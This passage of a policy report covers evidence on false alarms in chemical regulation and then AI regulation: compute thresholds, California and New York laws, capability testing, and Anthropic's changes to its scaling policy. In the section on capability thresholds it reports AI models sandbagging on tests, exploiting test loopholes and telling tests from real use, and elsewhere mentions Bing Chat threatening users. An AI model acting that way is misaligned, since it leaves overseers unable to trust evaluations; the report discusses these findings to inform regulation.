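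So a company can overturn a classification by showing that experts left something out, even though judges won't replace the experts' conclusion with their own. This is more than Pfizer achieved. But the General Court, the Advocate General and the Court of Justice took three different views of how far judges may go in reviewing the experts' work, and the final ruling came almost six years after the classification was adopted. The Court of Justice also did not decide whether the danger came from an intrinsic property of the substance, a question that could matter for other powders.

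The annulment shows that the committee's reasoning was incomplete, not that inhaling titanium dioxide is safe. A better assessment could reach the same conclusion, so the regulator's loss alone doesn't make this case a false alarm.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a volume on historical misses, cases in which officials had ignored early warnings. Its editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of false alarms but received no suitable ones. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in a later volume, is a more systematic search for such examples. They reviewed the literature, interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most of the cases came from a few books and articles by critics of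 regulation.

Hansen and Tickner counted a case as genuine only if it passed two tests. Regulators must have acted against a suspected risk, for instance with a ban or a warning label, and later evidence must show with "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. They took that phrase from a scale used in climate science, on which it means a confidence of at least 67 per cent. To judge the evidence, they looked first at reviews by international bodies, then at national ones, and consulted individual journal articles only when neither was available. Only four of the 88 cases passed:

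| Verdict | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk (about a third) | Acid rain | It damaged sensitive mountain forests in the eastern United States |
| Not yet settled (about a third) | Mobile phones | Too little evidence on use for more than ten years |
| Alarm without regulation | The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism | Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine |
| Risk defined too narrowly | Nuclear power | Critics overlooked radioactive waste and cost |
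| One risk traded for another | Nitrites in cured meat | A ban could have led to more botulism |
| Genuine false alarm (four cases) | Saccharin | Regulators wrongly believed that it caused cancer in humans |

The other three genuine cases are a mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, a decision to plant extra maize in 1971 because officials expected a crop disease to return, and the FDA's reluctance to allow food irradiation, which kills germs. The vaccination and the extra planting did not restrict a technology, so only saccharin and irradiation are false alarms of the kind companies complain about.

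The review corrects a common exaggeration by critics, who often present a public scare as proof of excessive regulation even when regulators did nothing, as with the vaccine and autism. But its 88 cases are accusations of excessive regulation, not a sample of precautionary decisions, so "four out of 88" shows only that most of the accusations failed the review's tests and can't be read as an error rate for such decisions.

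Those tests are also demanding, because it is very hard to prove that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner point out that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had placed only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". Roughly 29 of the 88 cases were unsettled. If all of them involved regulation and later proved harmless, the number of genuine false alarms would rise from four to about 33, or 38 per cent of the total.

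The review first appeared as a journal article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the idea of testing precaution against past cases but objected that Hansen and colleagues had used questionable criteria to label many highly uncertain risks as real. Acid rain is one of the better-supported cases, but calling the risk real doesn't show how widespread the harm was. The American research programme that found damage to some mountain forests also reported that most forests were not known to have suffered. A critic could therefore accept that the risk was real and still think the regulations cost too much.

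Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false alarm can't settle that dispute, because it excludes every case in which officials overreacted to a small but real danger, as well as bans that replaced one danger with another. Marchant and Mossman cite an expert review which found that vets gave animals more antibiotics to treat disease after the EU banned their use in feed. Even if the extra treatment had done more harm than the ban prevented, the ban would not count as a false alarm as long as the original risk was real.

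### False alarms that were reasonable decisions

Acting on a false alarm isn't necessarily a bad decision. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu, and one died. The strain resembled the one behind the 1918 epidemic, and every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic. President Ford committed $135 million to vaccinating the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine before the programme ended, but the epidemic never came, and the programme led to some deaths.

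The flu epidemic of 1968 caused an estimated 3.9 billion dollars in losses and about 33,000 deaths in the United States. If vaccination could have halved the financial loss from a similar epidemic, it would have been worth 135 million dollars as long as the chance of an epidemic was above about 7 per cent, not counting lives saved or side effects. Officials could reasonably have put the chance much higher, given what they knew in the spring of 1976.

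They may still have overlooked a better option. One member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Waiting could have had option value. Others, including the director of the Center for Disease Control, thought distribution would then take too long, and the committee never properly discussed the idea. It is fairer to criticize the decision for that lack of discussion than for the fact that the epidemic did not arrive.

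Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are few compared with misses, and that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precaution. Their four cases have little in common, and they infer from this that regulators need to be flexible. Four cases are too few to support that recommendation, and one of them, a maize shortage that never happened, has little to do with regulating chemicals. The agency's case studies of misses are detailed and often damning, but its editors were looking for misses when they chose them, which weakens the comparison with false alarms.

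### Why misses are easier to find

Even an unbiased search would probably find more misses than false alarms. A harmful product on sale injures people, and some of them or their doctors will eventually notice. A mistaken ban is harder to detect, because the manufacturer has little reason to pay for more research once it has lost its market. Suppose, with invented figures, that regulators wrongly ban 100 products and wrongly permit another 100. If half of the misses come to light but only 5 per cent of the false alarms do, historians will find ten times as many misses as false alarms.

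Saccharin shows how a false alarm can be discovered. Saccharin stayed on sale, so its makers and users had good reason to care about later research. Red No. 3 may be another false alarm, but the FDA banned it too late for the review to include it.

None of this shows that false alarms are common, and a few missed hazards on the scale of asbestos could do more harm than many unnecessary bans. For new technologies, the review is useful mainly as a warning against treating a critic's list of scares as evidence. Its cases come largely from chemicals, food, medicine and energy, and it does not estimate how often early fears about an unfamiliar technology turn out to be correct.

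### A hundred risks in Europe and the United States

People who argue about false alarms and misses often assume that Europe is cautious and the United States is not. In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) tested this assumption on a random sample of risks, because earlier researchers had mostly compared a few famous cases. They gathered lists of risks from published studies, reduced almost 12,000 entries to 2,878 distinct risks, and drew 100 at random. They then compared the American and European rules on each risk for every year from 1970 to 2004.

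A risk scored +1 for each year in which Europe had the stricter rule, −1 for each year in which the United States did, and 0 if the rules were equally strict or the researchers could not tell which was stricter. Two of the researchers scored every risk independently and then settled their differences by discussion. They weighted each score from 0 to 3 according to how confident they were in it.

Averaged over all the risks and years, the score was very close to zero, with no statistically significant difference between the two sides. There was weak evidence that Europe had become relatively stricter since about 1990. Even in 2004, however, its average lead was less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to +1. The individual risks followed very different paths:

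| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout, or no information | 33 |
| Europe became relatively stricter | 21 |
| The United States became relatively stricter | 14 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| The United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Back and forth, or another complex pattern | 12 |

A company therefore can't infer from a jurisdiction's reputation how it will treat a particular product. Fabry and Garbasso (2014) reach a similar conclusion in *The Reality of Precaution*, their summary of a later book on the same comparison. They describe precaution on both sides as occasional and selective. But selective regulation isn't necessarily arbitrary. A government that responded correctly to every danger would be strict about some risks and relaxed about others, so we can't tell from an average near zero whether a government did this or chose at random.

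The scoring has other limits, most of which Hammitt and colleagues acknowledge. They compared laws as written, without checking whether anybody enforced them. They gave slight differences the same weight as large ones, and trivial risks the same weight as deadly ones. Some rules were also hard to compare. For example, the United States allowed ozone in city air to exceed its limit only once a year. The European limit was lower, but cities could exceed it 26 times. The researchers could not easily say which rule was stricter without knowing how ozone levels varied over the year.

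The default score of zero may also make the two sides look more alike than they are, because the researchers scored 12 of the 100 risks as equal throughout after finding no information on regulation in either place. The original lists came mainly from English-language academic work, much of it on how people perceive risk. The sample could include only technologies already on such lists, so the study provides little evidence about how either government treats dangers that have just emerged.

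### Using the differences to measure errors

Hammitt and colleagues did not measure accuracy, but their data could help others do so. For 67 of the 100 risks, either Europe or the United States had stricter rules than the other for at least part of the period. If Europe restricts a chemical that the United States permits, researchers can look for harm among Americans who still use it. Clear harm would count as a miss by the United States. If later American evidence shows that a European ban was unnecessary, the ban would count as a false alarm. This partly solves the problem of products that nobody studies after a ban.

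To avoid choosing cases with hindsight, researchers would need to draw the sample when regulators make their decisions. For each product, they would record what officials knew, how likely they thought harm was, what they decided and what losses they expected from the decision. They could then follow permitted and restricted products for the same length of time and judge the results by the same standard of evidence. They would also need to estimate all the losses from each error, because a simple count of errors doesn't include them.

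Even this would leave some cases unresolved. Americans and Europeans differ in diet, health care and working conditions, so a difference in illness might have another cause. If both governments permit a product, or both ban it, there is nothing to compare. Products whose harm takes decades to appear would remain unclassified until then, and many of the companies would have moved on to other products by that time.

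## Whether thresholds for advanced AI can be fixed in advance

Regulators of advanced AI can't wait decades to learn which of their decisions were mistakes, because developers replace general-purpose models within months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments: acting early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

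The evidence comes slowly, partly because developers can't always predict what a model will do after training, and partly because they keep much of what they learn to themselves. Outsiders can rarely repeat the work, since a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The best models also improve from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to pass.

### Evidence as a condition for regulation

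Some researchers and politicians want strong evidence of risk before governments take strong measures. In 2024 the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that policymakers should hold risks to a high standard of evidence before pursuing "highly committal" policy. Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar argument that September when he vetoed SB 1047, a California bill aimed at catastrophic harm from AI. The investor Martin Casado wanted regulators to first establish the marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. If a search engine already finds the recipe for a poison, a model that repeats it adds little danger, and restricting the model would do little good.

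This is a good argument against banning models on a hunch, but Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object to its use against regulation in general. They argue that the existing evidence is a biased sample of the dangers, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers study what they can measure. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company patched the fault but never published a report on the incident.

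A record of safety can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think those successes led engineers to neglect warnings. Nine safe flights alone rule out only failure rates above about 28 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for more evidence with those of the tobacco industry's defenders in the 1960s. The resemblance is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that today's calls are wrong. Someone who had asked for more evidence of a swine flu epidemic in 1976, for example, would have been right, because the epidemic never came.

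More usefully, they separate two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they do it, like a rule requiring nutrition labels. They argue that scientific ignorance can justify postponing substantive regulation but is a reason to adopt process regulation, which produces the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for process regulation, including registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States one.

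The two camps have fairly similar views on reporting. Bommasani and his co-authors also called for a registry and incident reporting, though Casper and colleagues criticize them for giving regulators no particular role. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends several forms of "evidence-generating policy" because current evidence is limited. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes reporting by leading developers as a great help to research on shared risks.

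Process rules don't resolve the dilemma by themselves, because officials may collect evidence and not act on it, as the American highway safety agency apparently did. Some of the 15 goals, such as independent risk assessments, are also expensive. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to take the most burdensome steps. That is a fair answer for those companies, but it doesn't cover small newcomers, so a legislature still needs a trigger to determine who must comply.

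### A duty under international law

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law obliges states to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction, even though scientists don't agree on how likely that is. They base this obligation on the right to life together with precaution, which they consider a general principle of international law. They point out that existing laws deal with narrower problems such as privacy and consumer safety.

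The legal premise is open to dispute. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the exact scope of the principle is still debated. In a 1998 case on hormone-treated beef, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body declined to decide whether precaution had become a principle of general international law.

The factual premise in Druzin and colleagues' argument is a general agreement that the risk is "non-zero". A trigger of non-zero risk would be hardly stricter than the bare possibility in Manson's catastrophe principle, and it would apply to a great many other activities. Druzin and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of the AI researchers who answered thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as nuclear war. The survey is better support than bare possibility, but opinions about an unprecedented event are weak evidence of its probability.

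Even if a court accepted the whole argument based on the right to life, it would establish only that governments must do something. A developer could not work out from that right whether its next model needs a permit, an audit or a published report.

### The European Union's computation threshold

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as having "systemic risk", roughly the potential for large-scale harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure, Article 51 also sets a numerical threshold that developers can use. A model is presumed to have such capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

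Developers can estimate this figure before training starts. For the usual kind of language model, a common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold, while 17 trillion tokens would put it just above.

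A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. With the notification, the developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the extra duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as its size, test results and number of users. The developer of a designated model can ask for a new assessment after six months.

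The presumption is what chemical regulators would call a default assumption, and evidence can displace it in either direction. This helps when the presumption fits a case badly, but the conditions for departing from it are vague. The EPA lists the findings a manufacturer needs to show that a chemical's kidney tumours in male rats do not indicate a risk to humans, whereas AI developers have no comparable list for showing an absence of systemic risk.

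The Act also lets the Commission change the threshold, or add benchmarks and other indicators, by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object. This process is far quicker than amending the Act, but a company that plans a two-year project around the threshold can't be sure it will stay the same.

Under the European rules, a developer whose model crosses the threshold can still sell it, but must test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Because the model isn't banned, a crude threshold is easier to accept. Casper and colleagues concede that computation can be a poor proxy for danger, but think it may be the only workable one until governments can evaluate models well themselves. They also note that when a threshold only triggers registration, a false alarm means some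 unnecessary paperwork for the company. The European duties go well beyond registration, so a false alarm there burdens a company more, though still much less than a ban would.

### The Code of Practice and the postponed rules

The Act's duties are general. It does not specify how much a developer that must "mitigate" systemic risk has to do. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act.

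In the chapter on safety and security, signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle for systemic risks that can't yet be fully assessed with the available data. They agree to consider where current trends in research and adoption are heading when they identify risks. Precaution therefore widens the range of risks a company examines to include some that its present model can't cause, but it doesn't determine what the company must do about them.

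Signatories also define risk tiers by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached, and explain how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. Developers therefore propose the thresholds at which they would have to change what they are doing, although the legislature sets the threshold at which their duties begin.

A legislature can fix a trigger before the requirements are ready, as happened with the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers were due to comply with most of these rules from 2 August 2026. The technical standards for compliance were late, and the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A recruitment company could have known for two years that the law covered its software without knowing which tests or records would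 satisfy it. The duties for general-purpose models took effect earlier, in August 2025.

### California and New York

Newsom commissioned the California report after his veto, and in September 2025 he signed a different bill, SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows it closely:

| | European Union | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
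| Training computation | Above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Revenue needed for the heaviest duties | None | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year |
| Main duties | Evaluate models and reduce systemic risk | Publish a safety framework and reports | Publish a safety framework and reports |
| Reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
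| Duties apply from | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Someone who trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations therefore has extra duties in Europe but none under either state law. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that one side is wrong about the danger. Legislators who impose heavier duties should think harder about who must meet them, but the European law has both the heavier duties and the lower threshold.

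The revenue condition spares companies that might struggle with the cost of compliance, and it is easy to apply because a company knows its own revenue. But revenue is unrelated to how dangerous a model is, so a well-funded start-up with few customers could train a model as capable as any of its rivals' and still escape the heaviest duties. A legislature worried mainly about missing dangerous models would leave the condition out.

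California's SB 53 also sets numerical thresholds for catastrophe. It covers risks that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk. Like the hypothetical solvent rule, the law makes one part of the principle exact and leaves others open. It defines the harm and the companies covered, but lets each company decide how much evidence is enough and how to respond.

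SB 53 also requires annual reviews. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether the legislature should update the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. The legislature can ignore the advice, and unlike under a sunset clause, the existing definitions then stay in force.

### Drift in the computation threshold

Very few models exceeded a threshold of 10^25 operations when legislators were negotiating the AI Act. By June 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI had counted over 30 models trained at roughly the scale of GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, and Epoch places it above that threshold.

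Models trained with more computation are no longer reliably more capable. In September 2025, Epoch estimated that OpenAI had probably used less computation to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was generally the better model. A legal threshold set between those two amounts of computation would have applied only to GPT-4.5.

Developers now gain more from techniques they apply after the initial training. Bengio and colleagues warn that one of these, inference-time scaling, may make training thresholds less effective. It lets a model use more computation to reason through intermediate steps before answering, so developers can improve performance without increasing training computation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and then lets it work 100 times as long on each problem. The model may outperform a rival trained with 2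 × 10^25 operations, yet only the rival exceeds the European threshold.

Better training methods also make it hard to fix a threshold in advance, because they reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability. In another invented example, that amount falls by two-thirds each year, so an ability that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^24 in two years. The Commission would then have to lower the threshold to about a ninth of its present level to keep covering every model with that ability. It would have to raise the threshold instead if it wanted to cover only the most advanced models and the largest developers kept using more computation.

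The Commission therefore can't correct the number by measurement alone. It has to decide whether the threshold represents a fixed level of danger or how close a model is to the most advanced ones. A fixed level makes sense if society's defences stay the same, because a model that could help someone build a weapon is no safer when a hundred others could too. A relative threshold makes sense if the most advanced models are the least understood and society adapts to older ones. The Act points towards a relative threshold, since it compares models with the most advanced ones, so a company might expect the number to rise over time.

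### Thresholds based on capability

A legislature could set a threshold for what a model can do instead of using a proxy. Applying that threshold would require tests, whose results can vary greatly with how testers run and score them.

Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on elicitation, which means drawing out what the model can do, for instance by rewording the instructions, giving it software tools or training it further. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Principles to Rules* that elicitation can significantly raise the ability that testers observe, and that the best method can differ from one model to another. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model completes 35 per cent of a set of hacking tasks when testers simply ask it to, and 65 per cent when they also give it tools. It would fall below a legal threshold of 50 per cent without the tools and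 above it with them.

Scoring causes similar problems. Bengio and colleagues note that many tests use multiple-choice questions, which models can sometimes answer using shortcuts, so their scores overstate their ability. They also report that models now exploit loopholes in tests more often. Testers must decide whether to count an attempt that exploits a loophole as a success.

To be predictable, a law that sets a threshold score for advanced AI would also have to fix the test set-up and the scoring method. If users can get a higher score by adding widely available software, a precautionary regulator should count that score, because a criminal would use the better set-up too. If a model scores well by exploiting a loophole in the test, however, its score doesn't show that it can complete the task, though the cheating may be worrying in itself. The regulator should probably record cheating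 separately from completed tasks.

Even a repeatable test may not measure the danger. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between test results before release and behaviour in use. In one study they describe, language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests, however, hardly differed from those of more reliable versions. In experiments, researchers have also seen models underperform on tests, which they call sandbagging. More models now distinguish tests from real use, so a low score is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

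A fixed capability threshold also gives developers a reason to aim just below it. Volkswagen did something similar when it programmed diesel cars to run cleanly during emissions tests. A computation threshold is harder to game this way because it measures the computation a developer uses, not how the model performs on a test. A regulator could use a computation threshold to choose which models to test, and officials could then consider the results when making a decision. This would restore much of the flexibility that a fixed threshold removes, but would make regulation somewhat less predictable.

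### From principles to rules

Schuett and colleagues recommend that legislators first require developers of AI systems at or near the most advanced level to follow broad principles, such as keeping risk at an acceptable level. Regulators and independent experts would closely monitor how developers comply, while governments urgently built up their own expertise. As good practice emerged, regulators would replace many of the principles with specific rules.

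The proposal depends on close supervision, because a principle alone would let each company decide what is acceptable. Schuett and colleagues suggest that developers might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, before they deploy it, and that some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices. Companies would then hear objections early, but the regulators in their offices may come to adopt their views.

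They don't want everything to start as a principle. They assessed nine safety practices from a British government paper by asking, among other things, how well people understand the risk and whether anyone knows which behaviour would reduce it. These are most of their answers:

| How specific the requirement should be at first | Practice |
|---|---|
| Fairly specific | Reporting information about models, marking AI-generated material, and receiving reports of ordinary software flaws |
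| In between | Protecting models against theft |
| General | Policies for more capable models, dangerous-capability tests, preventing misuse, and auditing training data |

The statutes fit this pattern fairly well. California can set a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents because officials know what a report is for and how long it takes to write. They know much less about which safeguards would make a dangerous capability acceptable, so SB 53 requires a framework but does not dictate its contents.

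Schuett and colleagues state the assumptions behind their proposal and accept that anyone who rejects them might prefer more rules from the start. They assume, for example, that developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty because they are few and rich. This was reasonable in 2024, and it is also supported by Kaplow's argument that standards are cheaper than rules when a regulator sees few cases. The growing number of large models weakens it, because judging each one separately becomes more expensive and some of the developers will be less wealthy.

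Citizens can't check whether a company has kept risk "acceptable" as easily as they can check whether it filed a report on time. Publishing companies' safety cases, with trade secrets and dangerous details removed, would help citizens judge the risk.

Principles-based regulation also assumes that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can prescribe them. This is often true, just as an examiner may spot a gap in a proof that she could not have written. But if nobody can yet tell from tests how a model will behave in use, a regulator who reads a safety case may be as uncertain as one who has to write a rule. Principles are then more flexible than rules, but they may be no more effective.

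Developers' commercial incentives also differ from the public interest. Schuett and colleagues admit that this could support either principles or rules. Companies may interpret a loose principle in their own favour, or they may follow the wording of a precise rule while defeating its purpose.

Regulators sometimes move from rules to principles. American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements for power plants. They shifted towards broader principles from the 1990s, because the requirements had failed to prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island and the industry found them too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues note that these regulators at first knew more than the industry, because the military had developed nuclear technology, whereas most expertise on advanced AI is within companies.

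### When a principle should become a rule

Schuett and colleagues list questions to ask about each requirement but do not give measurements that would answer them. A legislature could specify observations that would answer these questions. The following suggestions are this report's own.

Independent teams that test the same model against a capability threshold should reach the same decision. Suppose the threshold is a score of 50 and a model's true score is 40. If the teams' results scatter around the true score with a standard deviation of 10, about 16 per cent of tests will wrongly place the model above the threshold. If the standard deviation is 3, only about one test in 2,300 will.

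The test must also predict harm. Regulators could record each model's results before release and compare them with incidents during the following year. If models above the proposed threshold cause no more incidents than those below it, fixing the threshold would make regulation predictable without separating more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. Some harms are too rare or too severe to study this way, so officials would have to rely on controlled experiments, such as testing whether a model helps volunteers with a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one.

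A regulator needs evidence that a safeguard works before requiring it. If several teams of skilled attackers fail to get around the safeguard over many months, and competing companies have adopted it independently, the regulator has good reason to require it by name. Adoption by companies is not enough on its own, because they may all have chosen the cheapest option.

A rule must also stay useful for longer than it takes to amend. If officials need 18 months to amend a test and developers learn to pass it in six, the rule will be out of date for most of its life. Past revisions can indicate how long a rule would last. A regulator that has rewritten its guidance on a safeguard three times in two years should probably keep it as guidance rather than make it a binding rule.

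Officials need to be able to check compliance without depending on the company. One way to test whether they can is to give the regulator's teams a safety case in which an independent expert has hidden a serious flaw. If most teams miss it, the government should spend more on staff before it writes more rules or trusts its own supervision.

The EU's presumption could supply another kind of evidence. When a developer successfully argues that its model poses no systemic risk, the threshold has produced a false alarm. When the Commission designates a model below the threshold, the threshold alone would have missed it. With 40 models above the threshold, it would be working fairly well if two were exempted and the Commission added one from below, but not if 15 were exempted and the Commission added ten. False alarms would be undercounted if small companies can't afford to argue their case, and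 misses would be undercounted if the Commission doesn't look carefully below the threshold, so an outside body should also examine a random sample of models on each side.

A legislature could publish these conditions when it adopts the principles. Developers would then know which requirements are likely to become fixed rules and what evidence would cause that, though not yet the final number. Those who wanted the certainty of a rule would also have a reason to pay for better tests, but the regulator should choose who runs them.

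## Whether AI developers keep commitments made in advance

Several AI developers have published conditions of this kind, in which they name a dangerous capability and promise what they will do if one of their models has it. Governments, customers and rivals can plan around such a promise only if the company keeps it even when doing so would hurt its business, for example by requiring it to stop training while a competitor moves ahead.

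### How an if-then commitment works

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop these promises in 2023, described them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In an if-then commitment, the developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. His main example is a model that could help a novice make a weapon of mass destruction:

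| Part | Karnofsky's example |
|---|---|
| Capability | The model could advise someone with a university education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, well enough to give them (say) a 10 per cent chance of releasing a catastrophic weapon |
| Test | Experiments or sets of questions that indicate whether the model is close to this |
| Safeguard | Determined users reliably fail to get the advice, and terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal the model |
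| Pause | Without these safeguards, the developer does not release the model or even store it |

The test is the hardest part to design. The ideal test would be to give novices the model and see whether they could make a biological weapon, which is out of the question. Researchers can substitute a harmless pathogen, but such experiments are slow and expensive. Most developers therefore use questions that are easier than the real task. A low score suggests that a model is probably not dangerous, but a high score doesn't establish whether it is. These questions therefore become less useful as models improve, and the developer needs the slow experiments just when it most wants to release its product.

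If-then commitments appeal to people who disagree about whether AI will soon have dangerous capabilities. Someone who expects those capabilities soon will expect the safeguards soon, and someone who doesn't expect them at all will think the promise requires little beyond testing. But agreeing to a promise that seems undemanding does not show that a company would keep it if doing so required a large sacrifice. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He saw them as prototypes for regulation, and suggested that early ones could include an escape clause that applies if someone who hasn't made the same promise is close to building a more capable model.

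### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each level paired a set of capabilities with the safeguards they required. The company said it would "pause the scaling" or delay the release of new models if it became able to build more powerful models faster than it could follow the safety procedures.

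The company also explained how it would avoid overshooting a level. It would test a model each time the effective computation used in training (a measure that also counts better training methods) had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. It planned to design tests that would trigger while the model was still short of the dangerous level by a factor of six in effective computation. A model that narrowly passed one test could therefore undergo a fourfold increase before the next without becoming dangerous.

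Anthropic promised to pause training and investigate if a test triggered before the safeguards were ready. It could resume if the test proved too cautious, but only after publishing a better one. Otherwise it would wait for the safeguards. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic could depart from its promise in two ways. It could loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe. It could also amend the policy if its board approved the change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of its directors. The company had to publish any amendment before acting on it.

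Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on the British government's proposals, called the promise to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the company's policy. The promise survived the next three versions, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. The last of those versions, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

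### What changed in version 3.0

In February 2026 the company replaced that commitment with a much more conditional one in version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026):

| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause training or delay release | Delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Stricter safeguards for more capable models | A commitment by Anthropic | A recommendation to the whole industry, alongside Anthropic's own less demanding plans |
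| Dangerous models from other companies | No excuse for Anthropic to build one | A factor Anthropic may consider when deciding whether to proceed |
| Public reporting | Test results, where possible | A risk report every three to six months |
| Outside checks | Planned for some safeguards, such as expert attacks on the model | Roughly yearly review of procedures, and review of some risk reports |

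The remaining promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay until its own precautions are as good as its competitors' if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe.

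Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are equally advanced, and one of the competitors is careless. Anthropic has not promised to delay in this case, because it isn't in the lead and its competitors don't all have strong safety measures. Nor has it promised to delay if it can't tell what its competitors are doing. A close race with at least one careless or secretive company is very plausible, and it is also where a promise to pause would be hardest to keep.

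Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the overall danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. In announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) added three practical reasons:

- The thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
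- The American government had moved slowly on safety and was giving priority to competitiveness.
- One company might be unable to provide the safeguards for higher levels by itself. The research organisation RAND considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who did not want the company to tie itself "to the mast", as Ulysses did to resist the Sirens. The comparison also suggests what is wrong with the change, because Ulysses asked to be tied before he could hear the Sirens, knowing that he would later want to be free. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and had even written that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to build one. Critics can fairly object that the company withdrew its promise under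 the pressure the promise was meant to resist. The title of a report by the publication Transformer, *The end of voluntary pauses*, extends the point to the whole industry.

In Anthropic's favour, it changed the policy openly and before it reached the higher levels. It could have kept the promise in name by defining those levels so that compliance was easy, but it says it rejected that option because doing so would have undermined the policy's intent. Its argument about careless competitors may also be right. But even if version 3.0 is the better policy, someone who had relied on the 2023 text to predict Anthropic's actions in 2026 would have been wrong.

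### Anthropic's record before the change

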